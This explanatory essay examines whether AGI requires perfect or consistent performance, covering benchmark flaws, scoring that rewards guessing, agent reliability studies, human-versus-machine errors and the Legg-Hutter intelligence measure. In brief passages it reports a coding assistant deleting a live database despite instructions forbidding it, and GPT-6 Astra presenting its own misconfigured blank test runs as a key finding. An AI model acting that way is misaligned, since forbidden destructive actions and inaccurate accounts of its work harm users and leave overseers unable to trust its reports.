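In the widest audit so far, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model inspected 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major problems in 25.7 percent of the tasks, ranging from 13 percent in mathematics to 42 percent in safety tests. That figure is rough because the model makes mistakes. On three benchmarks with known flaws, between 41 and 71 percent of its findings matched a known flaw, depending on the benchmark and on how strictly the researchers counted a match. Some of the unmatched findings were real problems that nobody had recorded, but the model also missed some known ones. Even if the true rate were half as high, an honest solver could not get a perfect score on many of the tests.

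### Questions nobody can answer

A question can also have two reasonable readings when the answer key accepts only one. Someone who knows the subject perfectly still has to guess which reading the examiner meant. On ten such questions, with an even chance on each, that person would get five right on average and all ten right about once in a thousand tries.

Other questions have a clear answer that the solver cannot find out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Greater intelligence won't help a system work out a birthday that isn't public. For this reason, OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), concludes that accuracy "will never reach 100%", however large the model is and however well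 it searches and reasons. But it adds that a model can avoid false statements by saying that it doesn't know.

A system that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the other 40 has an accuracy of 60 percent, but it has said nothing false. A score below 100 percent therefore doesn't show that a system gave any false answers.

The argument is about the questions people ask in real life, and it doesn't rule out a perfect score on every test. OpenAI acknowledges that some models score nearly 100 percent on simple tests. A perfect score could also be possible on a test that included unanswerable questions, if it accepted "nobody can tell from this" as the right response. A test limits the possible score when it counts "I don't know" as a failure, as most tests do. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't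 know", while the tenth may give a little.

A test rewards guessing if it gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." An answer with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A system that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays would, on average, gain about three points and make about 997 false statements.

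When a test penalizes wrong answers, answering can lower a system's expected score. If the system has probability *p* of being right and loses *L* points for being wrong, its expected score from answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score when 30% sure | Expected score when 80% sure | Answer only if more than |
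|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0% sure |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 50% sure |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 75% sure |
| 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 90% sure |

Which of two OpenAI models scores higher can depend on whether wrong answers are penalized. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the other 52 percent. The older model has higher accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many false statements. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the older model would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model would score −4.

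A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), tested a possible remedy. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This reduced errors for all four, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71 to 61 percent.

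When the researchers then told the models how each question would be scored, the double-checking improved every model's score, including when there was no penalty and the models had to make their best guess. Without the double-checking, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was three points or more, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. But Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely say how confident they want an answer to be, so ordinary tests are closer to everyday use in that respect.

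### How little a perfect run rules out

A system that answers all 100 questions on a test correctly may still make mistakes on other questions, even if the answer key is flawless and every question has an answer, because the test is only a sample. If the system's true error rate is *p* and the questions are independent, its chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)^100. A system with an error rate of 1 percent therefore has about a 37 percent chance of a perfect score.

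A system with a true error rate of 3 percent has just under a 5 percent chance of answering all 100 questions on a test correctly. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that a system with no errors on such a test has a true error rate of no more than about 3 percent.

After a perfect score, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about three divided by the number of questions. It therefore takes about 3,000 questions without a miss to show that the error rate is below one in 1,000, and no finite number can show that it is zero. Some of the most impressive tests are quite small. FrontierMath Tier 4 has 43 problems, according to Epoch AI, so even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 7 percent.

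The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. If a test has five puzzles in 20 slightly different versions each, and a system that can solve one version of a puzzle can solve the other 19, then 100 right answers are only five pieces of evidence. The same method would then allow an error rate of up to 45 percent.

A perfect score is weaker evidence of accuracy when it is picked out as the best of many results. If 20 systems with a 3 percent error rate each take a 100-question test, there is about a 62 percent chance that at least one of them gets everything right. A system that does will probably get the headline, though it is no more accurate than the others.

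### A percentage of what?

People who announce a score of 100 percent may mean at least three different things:

- Every item correct: the system's answer matched the key on every question.
- Every listed ability at human level: the system reached the human mark on each ability, as in the AGI Score, even if it got some items wrong.
- Parity with a human baseline: the system did as well as the chosen people did, which is roughly how ARC-AGI-3 uses the figure.

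Only the first of these is closely related to perfect accuracy, but only on the material in the test. *Humanity's Last Exam* says that high accuracy on its questions would show expert-level performance on closed academic problems, but would not by itself suggest AGI. The other two allow many mistakes. If the median adult gets 80 out of 100 words right on a vocabulary test, a system that also gets 80 right reaches 100 percent of the human baseline with 80 percent accuracy.

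## Whether machine errors are like human errors

A person and an AI system with the same score on a vocabulary test may have made different kinds of mistakes. The argument that people err too shows only that a machine can make mistakes and still be intelligent, not that a given machine's mistakes resemble human ones. Some of the better criticism of AGI claims is about whether they do.

Suppose a bookkeeper and a computer program each enter 2 out of every 100 invoices incorrectly. The bookkeeper sometimes swaps two digits, mostly late on Fridays, and often catches the mistake when the totals don't balance. The program copies every digit correctly but records all refunds from one supplier as charges.

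The bookkeeper and the program have the same error *rate*, but their errors differ in *kind*, because the bookkeeper knows how to enter an invoice and slipped, while the program has the wrong rule for refunds. The errors also differ in *predictability*. A manager who knows that the bookkeeper makes mistakes on Fridays can check Friday's work, but has no particular reason to check the refunds. The last differences are in *repetition* and *self-correction*, since the program will get the next refund wrong too, as will every copy of it at every other firm, and only the bookkeeper can correct their own errors.

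"People make mistakes too" is a good answer to a complaint about how often machines make mistakes. It answers the other complaints only if human mistakes have the same problems, which they sometimes do.

### Two ways to be right 90 percent of the time

Two systems with 90 percent accuracy can fail in different ways. An *erratic* system has a 90 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its chance of solving a given task eight times in a row is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43 percent. A *patchy* system always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth.

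| | Erratic system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved on all eight attempts | 43% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once in eight attempts | almost 100% | 90% |
| Tasks solved by a majority of three attempts | 97% | 90% |

If answers are easy to check, the erratic system is more useful, because its owner can try again when it fails. Trying again doesn't help with the patchy system, which fails the same tasks every time. But once its owner has learned which tasks those are, they can give them to someone else and trust the system with the rest, whereas the erratic system's answers always need checking.

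Real systems seem to fail consistently on some tasks and only some of the time on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

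The 2024 paper "τ-bench" reports a similar mixture in a much older model, GPT-4o, on simulated customer-service work. The model solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25 percent on all eight attempts. A system with the same single-attempt accuracy would have solved about 2 percent on all eight if its errors were purely erratic, and 61 percent if they were purely patchy.

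### How small errors add up

On long tasks, even rare errors matter a lot. If a job has 100 steps, each step has a 99 percent chance of going right, and a single mistake ruins the job, then the chance of success is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 37 percent. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9 percent, a difference that would hardly be visible on a leaderboard, raises the chance of success to 90 percent.

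Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, used this arithmetic in talks in 2023 to argue that models writing one token at a time are bound to drift into error. The argument is flawed because it would also prove that people can't write books. It assumes that steps fail independently, that every mistake is fatal and that nobody fixes mistakes.

The model assumes that every mistake is permanent, so it fails when a system can correct its own. If a system makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1 percent of steps leave lasting damage, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 37 percent to 90 percent. People get through long jobs in much the same way. A programmer makes plenty of mistakes in a day's work but finds and fixes most of them after the next test run.

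A system can't recover from a mistake that can't be undone or that it doesn't detect. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The simple calculation can also be too optimistic, because an agent that makes a wrong assumption at step 3 may base the next 97 steps on it.

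### Giving agents the same task five times

Engineers have no single agreed definition of reliability. In *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) define AI reliability as how consistently a system performs over time and under varying conditions. Rabanser's team at Princeton drew on aviation and nuclear safety to divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can identify when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do.

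Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 that other researchers had found faulty, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

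Their measure of consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all the tasks, where *p* is an agent's success rate on a task. An agent gets 1 for a task it always or never solves and 0 for one it solves half the time. Over many attempts, the patchy system would therefore score 1 and the erratic system 0.64, although they are equally accurate.

Over those two years of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Most agents coped well with the simulated technical faults, but many were still sensitive to changes in wording, a combination that would be odd in a human employee.

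The results on self-knowledge were mixed. Recent models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA the models haven't become noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some of the newest are worse. A model can have the first ability without the second, like a forecaster who announces a 70 percent chance of rain every morning in a town where it rains on 70 percent of days. The forecaster's confidence is right on average, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day.

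This is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically bring reliability, though the study used only two benchmarks, with one harness each. The newest OpenAI model it tested was GPT-5.5, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

They also don't show how consistent people are. Daniel Kahneman writes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that experienced radiologists who judge chest X-rays as normal or abnormal contradict themselves 20 percent of the time when they see the same image again on a separate occasion. Consistency is harder to measure on the tasks in GAIA, because someone who has spent an hour finding an answer will remember it the next time.

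### Mistakes on easy questions

People find a machine's mistakes most striking when the question is easy. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) looked for such mistakes in 15 older benchmarks. Developers had stopped using many of these because models scored around 95 percent and the remaining errors seemed to come from flaws in the benchmarks.

The researchers took a sample of questions from each benchmark and gave them to several leading models. They inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed contradictory or ambiguous questions, such as a problem about cows that begins with ten stalls and ends with twenty. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks. A perfect score should be possible on them, and only a perfect score counts as a pass.

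Bad questions explained most of the apparent errors on most of the original benchmarks, but real errors remained. The best of the 24 models, OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning setting, had an average error rate of 0.75 percent, not counting questions about images. It got perfect scores on 10 of the 15 benchmarks and missed 2 of 274 grade-school math problems. The weakest model had an error rate of 11 percent.

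A typical adult given 274 grade-school math problems would probably miss more than two, so the best model's error rate was low by human standards. But some of the errors were peculiar. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time, sometimes after correctly stating that it came first. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to round up division results that were already whole numbers. In one problem, it calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then answered 738. It did this more often when the answer was close to being a prime number, and 20 percent of the time when the answer was prime, a pattern that seems unlikely in a person.

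Vendrow and colleagues tested models that were current in January 2025, and simple errors have become less of a problem since. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which made the remaining gaps harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression, but o1 had already nearly eliminated errors on most of the platinum benchmarks.

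### Task length at 50 and 80 percent

The best-known measurements of AI agents use a 50 percent success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50 percent time horizon*, the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and METR also reports the length at which it crosses 80 percent.

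The 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR first reported a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the model's 50 percent horizon as about 4.9 hours, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

An agent's 80 percent horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon, because ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5 is 0.32. For Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. The model therefore failed at some quite short tasks and succeeded at some much longer ones, as a system with somewhat uneven abilities would, because length is only one of the things that make a task hard for a machine.

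METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have done so. That is a reasonable guess, but the measurements provide little direct evidence about near-perfect reliability.

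The horizons have grown quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that length is METR's usual 50 percent figure, Astra fails at about half of the tasks that long.

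METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

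*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own work with extrapolations of METR's chart. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows that a horizon on one set of tasks reveals little about reliability on another. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because some of the gap must come from comparing different tasks.

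### Mistakes of judgment

When a task has no answer key, someone has to judge whether the work is good enough. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls 65 percent "still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

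The next round, in November, covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

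Managers also send back employees' drafts, so falling short of 100 percent does not by itself show that a machine's errors are unlike a human's. Individual errors are more revealing than averages. In a pilot experiment in the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of its test runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Human scientists have also mistaken equipment faults for discoveries, but a careful one would want to know why a fifth of the results were blank.

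That is a failure of self-correction, and the November results suggest the same problem. Hong found that in research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. A system that can't tell which of two reports is better will struggle to improve the worse one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in similar tests in METR's November update, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

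Epoch dropped one task from its test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch has partly automated that job. That success rate was good enough, presumably because anyone can see when a chart is wrong.

### How people get things wrong

Critics who contrast human and machine errors tend to see human errors as more reasonable than they are. In a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. The solver must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About one person in ten gets this right. Many of the others choose A and 4, though nothing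 behind the 4 could break the rule.

Rewording the puzzle can make it much easier. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox used a rule about the legal drinking age, with cards showing people's ages on one side and their drinks on the other. About three-quarters of participants solved this version, although the logic was the same. So human errors can also be systematic, widely shared and sensitive to wording. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models, like people, reason better when a problem's content is realistic.

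People may have more of an advantage in correcting errors, at least when they work together. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students Wason's puzzle in 1998, about 9 percent of those working alone solved it, compared with 75 percent of groups that discussed it. Copies of one model might gain less from discussion if they all tended to make the same mistakes.

Part of the dispute is over what an error reveals. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished between *competence*, a person's knowledge of a language, and *performance*, what the person does with it on a given occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. In 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen applied the distinction to reasoning and argued that experiments like Wason's could not show that people lack the competence to reason well.

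Keith Stanovich and Richard West replied in 2000 that momentary lapses should be scattered at random. But people who get one puzzle wrong are more likely to get others wrong, and they tend to score lower on tests of general ability. Some human errors therefore show a real gap in competence, and people's abilities are partly uneven too.

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a machine's strange failure may mean that it lacks an ability, or only that something superficial stopped it from showing the ability. He thinks researchers can tell which only by placing people and machines under similar constraints.

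The main examples come from image recognition. Researchers had found that they could make meaningless patterns that an image classifier would confidently label as, say, an armadillo, which suggested that machines see very differently from people. But the classifier has to choose a label from a fixed list, while a person can say the pattern is meaningless. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess which label a machine had chosen, they did better than chance.

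Counting the letters in a word may be a similar case for language models. A model receives text as tokens rather than letters, so a miscount is perhaps more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. But this doesn't excuse every failure. If a system solves a task on three attempts out of five, it is fair to say that it has the competence and to treat the other two attempts as performance errors. If it fails all five, and still fails when someone rewords the task, the simplest explanation is that it can't do the task.

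The distinction between performance and competence can also count against machines, because good performance doesn't prove competence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen. They don't think this shows that the pigeons could reason abstractly.

### Whether reliability was part of the original idea

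The pigeons come from a reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues to Chen and colleagues, who had written in *Nature* that general intelligence doesn't require perfection. Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't require it either, but they argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues have quietly replaced this with high benchmark scores. On this view, mistakes matter when they show that a system can't be trusted outside the conditions it was trained for.

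Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that handling novelty was part of the idea of AGI early on, since Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition required an AGI to learn to solve new problems. The case that reliability was also part of it is weaker. Gubrud's 1997 definition doesn't mention reliability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely largely on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they say that robustness is at its core.

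Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's results over all computable environments:

Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

Here *V* is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. To score well, an agent must do well in many environments. But expected reward is an average over attempts, so it can be high even if some attempts are terrible. An erratic agent could get the same score as one that does well in some environments and badly in others. The definition therefore supports the demand for generality much better than a separate demand for consistency.

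Some of the reply's claims about what AI systems can do became outdated in 2026. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, but by September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's week-long tasks point in the same direction.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. This counts against the critics' description of AI mathematics as a set of isolated problems, some of them unsolved mainly because few people had tried. The critics could still say that such proofs recombine existing techniques, but many proofs by mathematicians do the same.

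The best evidence that AI systems can handle novelty is probably ARC-AGI-3, which puts a player into unfamiliar games with no instructions. Astra's score was nearly perfect with one harness (the software around the model) and 62.7 percent with another. It can clearly handle some kinds of novelty, but how well depends on the harness.

Other claims have held up better. The critics said that models depend on people to formulate, evaluate and correct their work. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the tests at Epoch and METR found models weakest at this kind of judgment. The critics also said that models are inconsistent and sensitive to wording, and the Princeton study confirmed this for models up to mid-2026. Their complaint that models are overconfident is now only partly right, because stated confidence has become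 more accurate but models still have trouble identifying their own wrong answers.

Their economic evidence was weak. They cite two papers from 2023 to show that AI can reliably perform only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but those papers estimated which work AI was likely to affect and did not test whether AI could do it reliably. Even if they had, the models of 2023 would be a poor guide to what AI can do now.

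### How much consistency to ask for

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also thinks that an AGI would have to be consistent. In interviews in 2025, he pointed out that models good enough to win medals at the mathematics olympiad could still get school mathematics wrong. He suggested, as a rough test, that a team of experts should need perhaps a couple of months to find an obvious flaw in an AGI, whereas anyone could find one in the systems of the time within minutes.

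This standard is demanding but allows some errors, since the experts do eventually find something. People might fail it, because a psychologist with Wason's four cards can find a flaw in most adults in about two minutes. Hassabis could reply that a flaw is obvious only if the task is easy for most people, and Wason's puzzle isn't. That seems right, but it means that human performance still sets the standard, with the added condition that the system doesn't fail unexpectedly at tasks people do reliably.

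Consistency in this sense is reasonable to ask of a general intelligence, because a system that fails at easy tasks may lack an ability that its other results seem to show. Asking for identical results on every attempt is less reasonable. Radiologists who contradict themselves on one X-ray in five are still intelligent, and doing the same would not make a machine less intelligent than they are, though a hospital would be right to want something better than either.

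## Whether a general system must succeed at every task

A system could give the same result on every attempt and still be unable to do whole kinds of task. Whether such a gap stops it from being generally intelligent depends on what "general" means, and people use the word in at least four ways:

- The *any-human reading*: a general system can do every task that some person can do.
- The *typical-human reading*: it can do every task that a typical person can do.
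- The *most-tasks reading*: it can do most of the tasks on a list of things people do.
- The *learning reading*: it can learn any task that a person can learn, even if it can't do the task yet.

Toby Walsh told Information Age he would be amazed if GPT-6 Astra had "matched all human cognitive capabilities", which suggests one of the first two readings. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage use the most-tasks reading. According to the AGI Society, they listed ten very different tasks and proposed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. ARC Prize's definition is about acquiring skills, so it is a version of the learning reading.

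The choice of definition can change whether a system counts as AGI, even when nobody disputes what it can do. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under three other kinds, including those based on learning.

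### A neurologist, a chess champion and a calculator

Oliver Sacks worked as a neurologist despite being face-blind all his life. He wrote that he had several times apologized for nearly bumping into a large bearded man, then realized he was looking in a mirror. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, presumably also manages everyday life about as well as other people, whereas a calculator only does arithmetic.

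| | Oliver Sacks | Magnus Carlsen | A calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-human reading | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Typical-human reading | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Most-tasks reading | Passes | Passes | Depends on the list |
| Learning reading | Fails if strict | Fails if strict | Fails |

The any-human reading requires a system to do every task that any human can do, a standard nobody meets. The typical-human reading is also too strict, though it seems more sensible. It excludes Oliver Sacks, who often couldn't recognize his friends' faces, as typical people can. Sacks practiced medicine and wrote more than a dozen books, so a definition of general intelligence that excludes him is wrong.

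The most-tasks reading handles both men well, but it needs a list of tasks, and someone has to decide what counts as one. A ten-digit calculator can add any of about 10^20 pairs of numbers. If each sum is a separate task, it can do far more tasks than any person will ever attempt. It fails the most-tasks test only if the list groups those sums under a heading such as "arithmetic", and there is no single correct way to group them.

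If generality means being able to learn any task, the calculator fails because it learns nothing. But people have trouble meeting a strict version of this standard too. Sacks never learned to recognize faces normally, and Carlsen probably couldn't learn to sing like a great soprano. The standard works better if it requires only competence and allows a few exceptions. It also can't require anyone to actually learn every task, because life is too short. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion, wrote that people can learn "anything not everything".

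Henry Molaison is a harder case for the view that generality is the ability to learn. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He could still reason and hold a conversation, and he scored above average on an intelligence test two years later. He could learn very little of what other people learn, but it would be strange to say that he had lost his general intelligence. The ability to learn may therefore not be essential to generality, though it is good evidence of it.

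How long the learning takes also matters. A program that tries every possible solution in turn will eventually solve many problems without much intelligence, as Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) points out. They conclude that intelligence involves learning as quickly as the problem allows.

### What an eight-year-old can do

Walsh predicted that people would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. On the any-human reading, one such task would show that Astra isn't AGI, since eight-year-olds are human. It would probably show the same on the typical-human reading, because typical adults can do most of what children can do. But many young children effortlessly pick up a native accent in a new language, which few adults manage, so a typical adult may also fail Walsh's test.

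Sacks certainly fails it, since most eight-year-olds can recognize their teacher.

If a general system is one that can do most tasks, a single failure lowers its count by one. Under a definition based on the ability to learn, a failure isn't evidence against the system's generality until someone has tried to teach it the task, just as an eight-year-old who has never seen a bicycle can't ride one but could still learn to.

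Walsh's prediction is also rather safe. Suppose a system can do 999 of every 1,000 things that eight-year-olds find trivial. If people try 1,000 of these at random, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and trying 5,000 raises the chance to over 99 percent. A popular model's users try far more than that, so finding one failure is weak evidence of how many there are.

A failure is more informative if its cause is known. Face-blindness affects one ability and leaves most of a person's life intact, but a system that can't keep track of where objects are will fail at many other tasks for the same reason. Someone who finds that Astra fails at a child's game should therefore find out what else it can't do. The failure matters little if Astra can do almost everything else, but hundreds of failures would count against it even on the reading that requires a general system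 to succeed only at most tasks.

### A measure with no pass mark

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected rewards over all computable environments, avoids the need to choose a list of tasks. Written out in full, the formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ,π)

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, even a person pressing buttons. Each environment, μ, such as a maze or a game of chess, responds to an action with an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V, the total the agent can expect, can't exceed 1 either. They measure an environment's complexity, K, in bits of program length on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K). The agent's score, Υ, is the sum (Σ) of V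 times this weight over all the environments.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because intelligent people favor simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next, which people don't consider a more intelligent answer than 10.

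Suppose there are only three environments: a game that rewards pressing two buttons alternately, a maze, and chess. Their complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The table gives each agent's expected reward in each environment.

| Agent | Buttons (1/2) | Maze (1/4) | Chess (1/8) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Even all-rounder | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
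| Quick learner that always loses at chess | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Agent that wins everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

The quick learner scores 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/8 = 0.65. It ranks above the all-rounder despite failing completely at chess, because its results in simple environments more than make up for that failure. The measure also sets no pass mark and gives no basis for choosing one. The all-rounder would pass if the mark were 0.5 but fail if it were 0.6.

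Legg and Hutter give simple environments so much weight that they rank the chess program Deep Blue below a very basic learner, which only keeps a table of how well its actions have worked and usually repeats the best one.

Even the most intelligent agent possible would not succeed everywhere. In one example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time. But this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, because intelligence means doing what is most likely to work given what one knows.

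A serious weakness of the measure is that it gives the simplest problems very high weight, a criticism mentioned in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013). A description of chess is many bits longer than a description of a two-button game, and a difference of 100 bits would make the weight of chess about 10^30 times smaller. An agent could therefore be unable to read, cook or play chess and still lose almost none of its score.

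The weights also depend on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter reply that changing it adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, and that the number is small for reasonable computers. But 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes his earlier proof that, for any environment, some reference computer makes that environment dominate every agent's score. If the environment were chess, Deep Blue would get a very high score. Hibbard repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the simplest possible reference computer, which might limit this problem.

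No one can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it "only a theoretical definition", unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Υ is still a useful example of a precise definition of generality that doesn't require success at everything. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well people would score, and suggested that some learning programs might not be far behind, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory input.

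### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

Yann LeCun goes further and denies that people are general at all. In December 2025, he said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), LeCun argues that people are very good at social interaction and good at some physical tasks, but lose easily to computers at chess and to calculators at arithmetic.

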